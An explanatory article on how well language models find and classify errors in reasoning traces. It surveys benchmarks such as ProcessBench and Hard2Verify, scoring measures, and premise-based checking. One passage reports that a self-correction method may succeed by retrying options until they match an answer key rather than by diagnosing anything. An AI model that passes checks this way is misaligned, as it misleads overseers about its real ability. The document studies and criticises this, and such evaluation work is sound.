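# How reliably language models diagnose errors in their own reasoning

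## What a diagnosis of a reasoning trace consists of

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It usually does better on a hard problem if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. A trace is the written record of this reasoning, or of the actions the model takes with tools such as a web browser. When the answer is wrong, the trace is the obvious place to look for the cause. Traces can run to hundreds of steps, so developers often use a language model to read them.

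The solver is the model that produced the trace, and the diagnosing model is the one that reads the trace to find and explain the error. In self-diagnosis they are the same model. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates same-model from cross-model correction because an experiment in which one model corrects another cannot show whether a model can improve on its own best answer.

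A trace consists of steps, each ideally one complete move in the argument or one action. Where a step ends is partly a matter of convention. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. They found that solvers divided their solutions very unevenly, some into fragments and some into long paragraphs, so they had a language model insert new paragraph breaks before any expert labelled an error. The prompt, the text the solver starts from, can also be divided into components, such as the task statement, a rule, a worked example or the output format.

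An example shows why all these parts matter. A prompt has four components: a task statement, the rule "round every intermediate result to a whole number", a worked example and an output format. The task is to work out a customer's change from £10 after buying three pens at £1.40 each. Step 1 of the trace gives the cost as £4.20, step 2 rounds it to £4, and step 3 subtracts £4 from £10 to get £6. The correct change is £5.80.

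Anyone reading this trace can see that the error starts at step 2, but readers may disagree about what caused it. Someone who looks only at the sum will call it an arithmetic slip and tell the solver to check its calculations. A reader who looks at the prompt will notice that step 2 follows the rule exactly, and will delete the rule. Checking the calculations leaves the rule in place, so the next run may well give £6 again.

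### Where, what kind, and which part of the prompt

A full diagnosis therefore identifies where the error is, what kind of error it is, and which prompt component, if any, caused it. A model can get one of these right and the others wrong, as when it calls the error in the pens example an arithmetic slip.

Some recent systems keep the answers separate. *DeFA* (2026), a method for explaining failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many actions), has a model choose the responsible step before classifying that step's own error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) sorted the origins of 95 failed agent runs into kinds, two of which match the rival readings of the pens example. They found 4 "specification" faults, where the brief was defective and the agent could not have known, and 40 "decision" faults, where the agent chose wrongly despite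 having adequate information. The pens example doesn't fit either kind well, because the rule is bad but an attentive solver might have noticed that rounding would give the wrong change. Wang and colleagues used a language model as annotator with no human check, and they call the kind labels the hardest part of their protocol.

Detecting that something is wrong is easier than any of this and can be done without a diagnosis. A cashier with the right answer knows that £6 is wrong without reading any of the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had eight models look for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags any solution whose final answer differs from the answer key. Averaged over faulty and correct solutions, the rule was right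 88.8% of the time, while the eight models, working without the key, averaged 63.7%. But the rule never locates an error, and it misses all 24 solutions that reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

A corrected answer is also poor evidence that a model diagnosed its error, because the model can reach the right answer by chance when it tries again. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured detection and correction separately on school mathematics problems with three older models. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet fixed 29% of them when told to check its work. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognised 82% and fixed 27%. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so the 82% may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

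### The first wrong step and the decisive step

In most benchmarks, the diagnosing model has to find the first wrong step, because people can reasonably disagree about whether later steps that build on an error are also wrong. In step 3 of the pens trace, for example, ten minus four is six, so the subtraction is valid, but it starts from a false total. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a solver that finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does flawless algebra with it. To avoid this disagreement, their benchmark numbers the steps from 0 and has the model return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

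Stopping at the first error predates ProcessBench. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score each step of a solution, using human labels that ended at the first incorrect step. This limited the labelling work because, they argue, judging whether a solution is correct already amounts to finding its first mistake when the answer isn't easy to check. It also simplified the comparison with training on final answers alone, since the step labels added only the position of that mistake.

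Researchers still disagree about what to count as an error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of proofs and solutions by leading models of 2025, also labels later steps and marks as wrong any that derive from an earlier mistake. Its annotators would fail step 3 of the pens example. The checking instructions in *OPV* (2025) are less strict and count a step as correct if the solver later corrects it properly. The rules used by Yeadon and colleagues fall between these two. They allow the solver to try an approach and drop it, but count any false claim made along the way as an error. The first wrong step in a trace can therefore differ between benchmarks, which is a reason not to compare their scores too closely.

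A person who wants to repair a failure may care more about the decisive step, the one whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this step formally. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The run τ′ is the result of replacing the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and letting the later actions adjust. Step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

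In the pens trace, step 2 is both the first wrong step and the decisive one. If it had kept £4.20, the subtraction would have given £5.80. In longer traces, these can be different steps because solvers recover from some mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) and found that agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. Those runs have a first wrong step but no decisive one, because they did not fail. Other runs in the collection failed, but annotators could not attribute the failure to any single mistake.

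*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure can become visible later than the error that caused it. In an example from *DeFA*, one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Both *DeFA* and the human label attribute the failure to step 16.

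The definition of a decisive step depends on what a correction would have changed, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this by experiment. They had three experts judge it from the logs of 184 failed runs, and each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels. Rerun tests, which make the correction and run the solver again, are the direct way to settle such questions. Wang and colleagues later compared 88 of these labels with their own estimates of where the fault that caused the failure first appeared. The two agreed in 40 runs. In 37, they placed the fault earlier, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the labelled step merely acted on it. In the other 11, they placed it later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed because of a different one.

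Yeadon and colleagues chose the first false step to avoid a second, less reliable judgement about which error mattered most. That step is therefore the better target for scoring a model's diagnosis, though it may not be the one to repair.

### Measures

Suppose a diagnosing model receives 100 faulty solutions and 100 correct ones. It flags 85 of the faulty solutions, so its recall, the share of faulty solutions it flags, is 85%. It names the right step in 70 of those 85, so its exact-step accuracy across all 100 faulty solutions is 70%. It also flags 10 of the correct solutions, which are false alarms, so its specificity, the share of correct solutions it leaves unflagged, is 90%.

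The ProcessBench score combines the second and third of these figures. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions, where only the exact step counts, and accuracy on correct ones:

2 × 70 × 90 / (70 + 90) = 78.75, or about 79%.

Zheng and colleagues call this an F1 score, although the usual F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right. The ordinary average of 70% and 90% would be 80%, so here the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a lopsided model. On the first-error task of Hard2Verify, Llama 3.3 70B had an ordinary average of 49.4% and a harmonic mean of 2.5%. Together these figures imply an accuracy of about 98% on one group of solutions and 1% on the other. Pandit and colleagues report that the weaker models they tested marked nearly every step as correct. (Readers of their paper should know that "positive" there means a correct item,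 so their true positive rate corresponds to specificity.)

Recall alone can mislead just as badly in the opposite direction. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest recall of the eight models, catching 97% of the faulty solutions, but it did so by flagging 94.5% of all solutions, and its specificity was 8%. Claude Fable 5 caught 73% with a specificity of 96%, which makes it far more useful. A model can also detect that a solution is faulty without locating the error. Without the answer key, the eight models on average named the exact step in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

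The choice of solutions to count and the quality of the labels can both shift an exact-step figure without any change in the model. Yeadon and colleagues count only faulty solutions, while other researchers include correct ones and give credit for the answer "no error". When six annotators tried out Yeadon and colleagues' labelling scheme, pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% on the exact step. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree, so ProcessBench contains the cases that people find clearer.

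### Finding and fixing

Much of this vocabulary comes from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had shown that models asked to correct their own reasoning often turned right answers into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues asked whether the models were failing to find errors or failing to fix them.

BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset for testing whether models can find mistakes, contains 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 model, each labelled with its first mistake or as free of mistakes. The five tasks were deliberately simple: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks that people labelled. The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located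 the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of traces when it judged them one step at a time. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% on its own traces. Some models hardly checked for mistakes. When given whole word-sorting traces, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right about all those without mistakes but none of the others.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers told it where the first one was. They cut the trace off just before that step, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. As a control, they did the same at a randomly chosen location.

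| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the true location of the error clearly helped, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding the error was the main bottleneck. "Can correct" overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the solver used in the first place. They also dispute that models cannot find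 their own errors, and report better results when the solver writes its reasoning as separate, complete steps.

A location must also be correct to be useful. When Li gave models their own guesses about where they had gone wrong, GPT-3.5-Turbo's correction rate fell from 27% to 16% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. DeepSeek's rose, but only from 5 to 8 of 30 errors.

A real case like the rounding rule came up in the making of BIG-Bench Mistake. While preparing the arithmetic traces, Tyen and colleagues found that the worked examples in the prompt, taken from an earlier benchmark, began with an incorrect reasoning step. PaLM 2 had reproduced that step in every arithmetic trace. The researchers deleted it before the annotators saw the traces, so the labels cover only later mistakes.

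## Finding the first wrong step

Tests of whether a model can locate an error usually follow the ProcessBench format, in which the steps of a solution are numbered and the model answers with the number of the first wrong step. The tests differ in which number means "no error". Zheng and colleagues, who introduced ProcessBench, count steps from 0 and use −1, while Samanta and colleagues count from 1 and use 0. An answer of 0 therefore means that the first step is wrong in ProcessBench, but that the whole solution is correct in Samanta and colleagues' experiment.

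The model usually writes out its checks before it gives the number of the first wrong step. One ProcessBench problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver, a small model called Qwen2-7B, states in step 0 that the cosine repeats every 360° and correctly reduces 568° to 208° in step 1. Step 2 uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos(−28°). Step 3 correctly rewrites this as cos 28°, but the right answer is 152. The human label marks step 2 as the first error. When QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger model trained to reason at length, was given this solution, it checked the steps in order and tested the rule with θ = 30°. The rule fails because the cosine of 150° is negative and that of 30° is positive, so the model answered 2.

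### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, published ProcessBench in December 2024. They collected 400 solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test set and 1,000 solutions to problems from each of three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labeled each candidate solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them, and the solution stayed in the benchmark only if three gave the same label. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones.

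The labels also showed that 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH.

The table gives the harmonic mean of each model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. Two rows show process reward models, which are trained specifically to judge steps. The others show general models prompted to do the same task.

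| Model | Score published | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | December 2024 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | December 2024 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | December 2024 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | December 2024 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
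| GPRM-14B (process reward model) | November 2026 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better than GPT-4o, which doesn't. On faulty Omni-MATH solutions, o1-mini identified the first wrong step 74.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o. The gap between o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview is larger than it appears in the table, because QwQ's scores come from a majority vote over eight readings, while o1-mini read each solution once. With a single reading, QwQ's average score was about 49.

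Some small models failed almost completely. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.1 because it reported an error in nearly every correct solution, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reported almost no errors at all and so averaged 6.7.

The newest row comes from *GPRM*, in which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 14 billion parameters to judge each step. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The larger model averaged 75.8, well below the 87.9 that o1-mini had reached two years earlier. The general models in the comparison all date from 2024, so the results show what small specialised models can now do but provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

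Errors in ProcessBench tend to come early, mostly in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH, so a model might do well by naming an early step without reading the solution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026) tested this with two small models and 200 faulty solutions from each collection. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step in 52.0% of cases and Mistral-Small-24B in 48.5%, while guessing by position alone reached at most 19.3%. On Omni-MATH, the models scored 33.0% and 32.0%, against 22.5% for guessing by position. So even small models gain something from reading the steps, though not much on hard problems.

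### Hard2Verify

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, so a diagnosing model that can work out the answer has a good clue to whether something went wrong. Pandit and colleagues count only about 10% of ProcessBench problems as open-ended, meaning they require a proof or an argument. In Hard2Verify, which they published in October 2025, the share is 78.5%.

Hard2Verify uses 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, drawn from 2024 or later where possible. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps and found 780 of them wrong. They marked a step wrong if its justification was inadequate, even if its conclusion was true. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps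 right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

Pandit and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, the diagnosing model labels every step as right or wrong. The second uses those labels to judge the whole solution, which counts as correct only if every step is. In the third, the model names the first wrong step or answers −1. The labels from the first task also identify the first wrong step, and the last column of the table scores that method. All scores are harmonic means, computed as before.

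| Model | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step, asked directly | First wrong step, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

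Every model in the table did better at judging whole solutions than at finding the first error. GPT-5 scored highest on all three tasks, but it still scored about 20 points lower at finding the first error than at judging whole solutions.

The wording of the prompt affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points when it labelled every step instead of naming one, and GPT-5 gained 6, but Seed-OSS-36B lost almost 12. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step forces a model to inspect each one more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well. They advise trying both prompts on the model one plans to use.

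Longer reasoning helped too. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest.

Scores on the older benchmark did not predict scores on this one well. Llama 3.3 70B had averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. Harder problems, stronger solvers, and the requirement to justify steps probably all contributed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general identity after showing it for only one input. The human annotators marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B passed it without mentioning the gap, which had produced no wrong number for a checker to notice.

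Pandit and colleagues describe several models as worse than random guessing, meaning they score below 50. That is too harsh for the first-error task, because the solutions average about nine steps and random guessing would identify the first wrong step far less than half the time.

Newer first-error scores are scarce. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a June 2026 survey, repeats the original figures, with GPT-5 at 69.7. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, May 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 mini on the benchmark, but measured the share of all wrong steps it found. With the original prompt, the model found around 90% of them. A step counted as flagged if any of eight runs per solution flagged it, which raises recall but also adds false alarms, so the figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's 69.7.

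### Giving the model a reference solution

A model may miss an error because it cannot solve the problem itself. If that were the only reason, giving it a correct solution for comparison should let it find the error. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on two sets of faulty solutions. VtG contains 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems, and the PRM800K test set contains 2,077 solutions, averaging 13.3 steps, to harder problems.

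The researchers asked six models to find the first wrong step in faulty solutions under three conditions. Each model received the problem and the faulty solution, either alone, with the reference solution, or with a corrected version of the faulty solution. The model had written this corrected version earlier, using the reference to fix the faulty solution with as few changes as possible while keeping its original approach. Every solution contained an error, so the percentages below are the share of solutions for which the model identified the exact first wrong step.

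| Model | VtG: no reference | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
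| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random step | 18.3 | | | 9.5 | | |

The reference solution helped five of the six models on both sets, by 4 to 15 points. Even when given a correct solution, the best of them missed more than a third of the errors in grade-school problems.

Srivatsa and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to comparing the faulty solution with the reference. In their example, the faulty solution has six steps and the reference has three, and no intermediate values match until the faulty solution's fourth step. The faulty solution also introduces an unknown x, whereas the reference calculates directly. A difference between the two may therefore be an error or just another way of solving the problem.

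The pens example shows the same thing. A reference solution would take two steps, multiplying to get £4.20 and subtracting to get £5.80. The faulty trace has three steps, and the rounding in step 2 has no counterpart in the reference. A corrected version of the trace would keep all three steps but leave the total at £4.20 in step 2, so it would first differ from the faulty trace at the wrong step.

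Corrected versions further improved most models' accuracy, especially on the harder problems. Llama 3.1 405B doubled its original accuracy on PRM800K. LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, barely improved beyond what it had gained from the reference. Srivatsa and colleagues suspect that LearnLM could already use a reference well because it had been trained to find students' mistakes.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, got worse. Its corrected versions often kept the first error and added false deductions later, so that the solution still ended at the reference answer. In one case it gave several contradictory values for x, although it could solve the same problem correctly from scratch, including the step it had failed to repair. When the researchers checked 90 corrected versions by hand, about 70% of this model's were accurate, compared with more than 93% for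 most of the other models.

Across the models, solving a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution. In a separate classifier trained to predict when a model would locate the error, whether the model could solve the problem accounted for 1.1% of feature importance. The similarity between the comparison text and the faulty solution, up to the error, accounted for 17.9%. Feature importance doesn't establish causes, but these figures are consistent with the gains from corrected versions.

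When the error was a misreading of the question, the models tended to name a step well after it. The calculations that follow a misreading can all be sound, so the error may not show until a result looks odd.

### Locating errors in the model's own trace

The solutions in these tests came mostly or entirely from models other than the one looking for the error. Samanta and colleagues instead had each model look for errors in reasoning it had just written. In February 2026 they reported results for eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters: three from the Llama 3 family, three from Qwen 2.5, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They used 100 problems from each of five benchmarks and 40 from a sixth. Three benchmarks cover competition mathematics, and the others cover arithmetic word problems, common sense and graduate-level science.

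The program prompts the model for only the next "observation, calculation, or deduction", adds this thought to the trace, and calls the model again until it gives an answer. If the answer doesn't match the answer key, the program numbers the thoughts and has the same model name the first one that contains a critical error, or return 0 if it finds none. The program then deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left. This can repeat for several rounds.

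In one of the traces, some particles decay on the way to a detector. A third survive at a certain speed, and the problem asks how fast they must go for two thirds to survive. The solver set up an inequality backwards at step 6 and reached a wrong answer at step 10. When asked for the first error, it named step 10. It tried again from step 9 and got the same answer because the bad inequality was still there. In the next round it named step 6, started again from step 5 with the correct decay law, and solved the problem.

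For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary continuous reasoning and then had to quote the passage where the error began. The program searched for the quotation and cut the text there.

Retries reached the right answer two to four times as often when the prefix, the reasoning kept from the first attempt, was free of errors. When the reasoning was divided into separate thoughts, cutting it before the step the model named as the first wrong one left an error-free prefix in about 60–80% of cases. With ordinary reasoning the figure was 30–45%, mostly because the models quoted a passage that came after the true error.

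These percentages measure how often the model's answer leaves an error-free prefix, not how often it names the exact step. Naming a step too early also counts as a success, so a model that always named the first step would score 100%. Samanta and colleagues checked for this and found that the larger models' answers clustered around the reference step, while the smaller models more often named a step that was too late.

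The reference steps are uncertain because no human labelled them. Three other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, each looked for the first error, and where they disagreed, the researchers took the earliest step any of them named. All three named the same step in only 51% of cases and came within one step of each other in 74%. Samanta and colleagues therefore present the percentages as a comparison between two ways of writing, not as measures of absolute accuracy.

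Even as a comparison, these results need care, because the two conditions differ in more than how the reasoning was written. In one, the model had to return a number, and in the other it had to reproduce a passage of its own text exactly. Small changes in spacing or wording could make the search for that passage fail, and the program found usable positions for both the model's answer and the reference in only 33.5% of the ordinary traces. ProcessBench shows that a finished solution can also be divided into numbered steps. Samanta and colleagues did not test that condition, so their results don't show whether the benefit comes from thinking in separate steps or just from having numbers to point to.

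The smaller models often had trouble even answering with a number. Only 47.4% of all answers followed the requested format, and for the rest the program took the last whole number in the response. This seems to have affected the results little, since the share of error-free prefixes was 65.1% among the correctly formatted answers in the main analysis and 62.6% when the researchers included the others.

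The two- to fourfold advantage of an error-free prefix is also small in absolute terms, at about 5 percentage points. This implies that a single retry from such a prefix succeeded only about 7–10% of the time. Some of the advantage may come from the problems rather than the prefix, since a model probably finds its error more easily on a problem it is close to solving.

Over repeated rounds of correction, seven of the models averaged 67.2% correct with separate thoughts, against 48.1% with ordinary reasoning. Part of that lead existed before any correction, because writing one thought at a time raised first-attempt accuracy by an average of 6.5 points. The answer key also contributed, because the program used it to decide when to stop. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the smallest Llama model went from 20% to 63%, but a solver can get many such questions right without diagnosing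 anything by trying new options until one matches the key. Samanta and colleagues concede that the method may work more through resampling than through real self-correction. When the models had to judge for themselves whether an answer was wrong, the basic version of the method changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Checking each step against its premises

In a long solution, most earlier steps are irrelevant to the one being checked. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) leave those steps out and keep only the step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC).

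In this method, a model first lists the premises of every step. It then checks each step on its own for calculation mistakes, and separately checks whether the step follows from its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps, with no further judgement from the model. If a step is sound in itself but rests on a wrong premise, the program labels it an accumulation error. Mukherjee and colleagues call a step that is wrong in itself a native error, and the first wrong step in a trace is always a native error.

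In the pens trace, step 1 (three pens cost £4.20) depends only on the question, and it passes. Step 2 (the total is £4) has step 1 as its premise. A checker that sees only the question and step 1 will flag step 2 as a native error, because £4.20 is not £4. Step 3 subtracts £4 from £10, so its premise is step 2, and the checker doesn't need to see step 1. The subtraction is right but the premise is wrong, so the program labels step 3 an accumulation error.

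The outcome changes if the checker is also given the instruction to round every intermediate result. Step 2 then follows from its premises, so the checker may well pass it. It would pass step 3 too, and find no error in a trace with a wrong answer. Premise linking tests whether each step follows from its premises, so it cannot detect a faulty premise.

To measure the benefit, Mukherjee and colleagues collected traces by Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of math problems. Some traces were correct, some had Llama's own errors, and some had errors that GPT-4o had inserted. OpenAI's o1-preview labeled the premises and errors. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

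The models found premises fairly easily. Llama 3.1 70B identified more than 96% of them on every problem set, and GPT-4o identified about 90% or more. Asking about every pair of steps separately took far more calls and gave worse results, because the models then counted indirect connections as premises.

When the models were given premises instead of the full context, GPT-4o's average accuracy in labelling GSM8K steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 71.4% to 81.9%. Most larger models improved on all four datasets, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama tested, fell by 5 points on MATH. Errors inserted by GPT-4o were easier to find than natural ones, so tests that rely on inserted errors probably overstate how well models find mistakes.

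Much of the gain, however, concerns steps after the first error. The figures for GSM8K traces with natural errors separate the kinds of step:

| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

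Accuracy rose most on accumulation errors, which are never the first error in a trace. Finding the first wrong step depends on accuracy on native errors, which rose, and on correct steps, which fell. A false alarm on an early correct step would be mistaken for the first error. If three correct steps precede the error and the judgements are independent, Llama 3.1 70B would identify the right step about 55% of the time with the full context and 53% with premises only, while GPT-4o would go from 42% to 46%. This calculation is crude, since one false alarm also affects the steps that depend on it, but it suggests that premise linking helps more with tracing how an error spreads than with finding where it starts.

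A checker that sees only premises also misses later steps, which can be informative. In the GPRM experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that a step-judging model without access to later steps misidentified the faulty step in 37.6% of cases. Adding the later steps reduced this to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to detours, which are steps that look mistaken until the solver uses them. Whether a detour counts as an error depends on the labelling rules, which differ between benchmarks.

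Barkallah and colleagues extend the idea of premises by having a model rewrite the whole proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the modules one by one, and another call to the model maps any errors back to the original step numbers. In a proof for a 2024 Olympiad problem, an early lemma established that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later module misused the lemma to mean that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The checker had the lemma's exact wording among the premises and caught the error.

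On Hard2Verify, this method found about as many wrong steps as direct prompting with the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, but raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage was clearer on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected errors, where it also found more of the errors. However, the model may change the proof while translating it, and so repair or introduce an error. Barkallah and colleagues therefore add an optional round in which the model compares the two versions and corrects any differences.

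## Naming the kind of error

After finding the wrong step, a model still has to identify the kind of error. Step 2 of the pens trace could be a calculation error, the result of a faulty prompt, or a misread instruction. The rounding rule's author may have meant whole pence, in which case £4.20 needs no rounding because it is already 420 pence. The fix would then be to explain the rule rather than delete it.

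### What a set of categories needs

Labels mean little if the same error fits several of them. *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark of agent traces, has one category for systems that deviated from the task ("Goal Deviation") and another for systems that failed to perform it ("Instruction Non-compliance"). *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises this overlap because it forces annotators to choose arbitrarily between the two.

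A simple test can sometimes separate neighbouring categories of error. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of linear algebra problems, classes a wrong value as a sign error if only its sign is wrong, and as an arithmetic error if its size is wrong. Anyone who knows the correct value can apply this test. It would class step 2 of the pens trace as an arithmetic error, which is consistent but gives no information about the rounding rule.

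Where no such test exists, the scheme needs careful questions. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into nine categories with a checklist of yes/no questions. For example, to decide whether an agent departed from its plan or misunderstood the user's goal, the annotator asks whether the plan itself was correct.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classifies an error by what it contradicts: the task instructions, something earlier in the trace, or another part of the same step. A further category covers abnormal responses from the agent's environment. The diagnosing model must quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. Step 2 of the pens trace agrees with its instructions but contradicts step 1, so it would count as a conflict with the history. The scheme has no category for an instruction that is itself wrong.

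A scheme also needs a rule for errors with several causes. Barke and colleagues allow one label per failed run, for the first failure from which the agent never recovered. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, has a model list every category that even partly fits. Fewer than 0.5% of its classified runs needed the label "other", but that is weak evidence that the list of categories is complete, because a model told to include partial fits is less likely to need "other". For the pens trace, a judge could report both the arithmetic and the instruction under the CocoaBench rule, but would have to choose between them under Barke and colleagues' rule.

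Finally, people must be able to apply the categories consistently. If two experts give the same error different labels, no model can agree with both, so human agreement sets a rough ceiling on any score. Researchers usually report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two people. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 between pairs of annotators, though on only 30 runs.

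### Two schemes, and how well people agree

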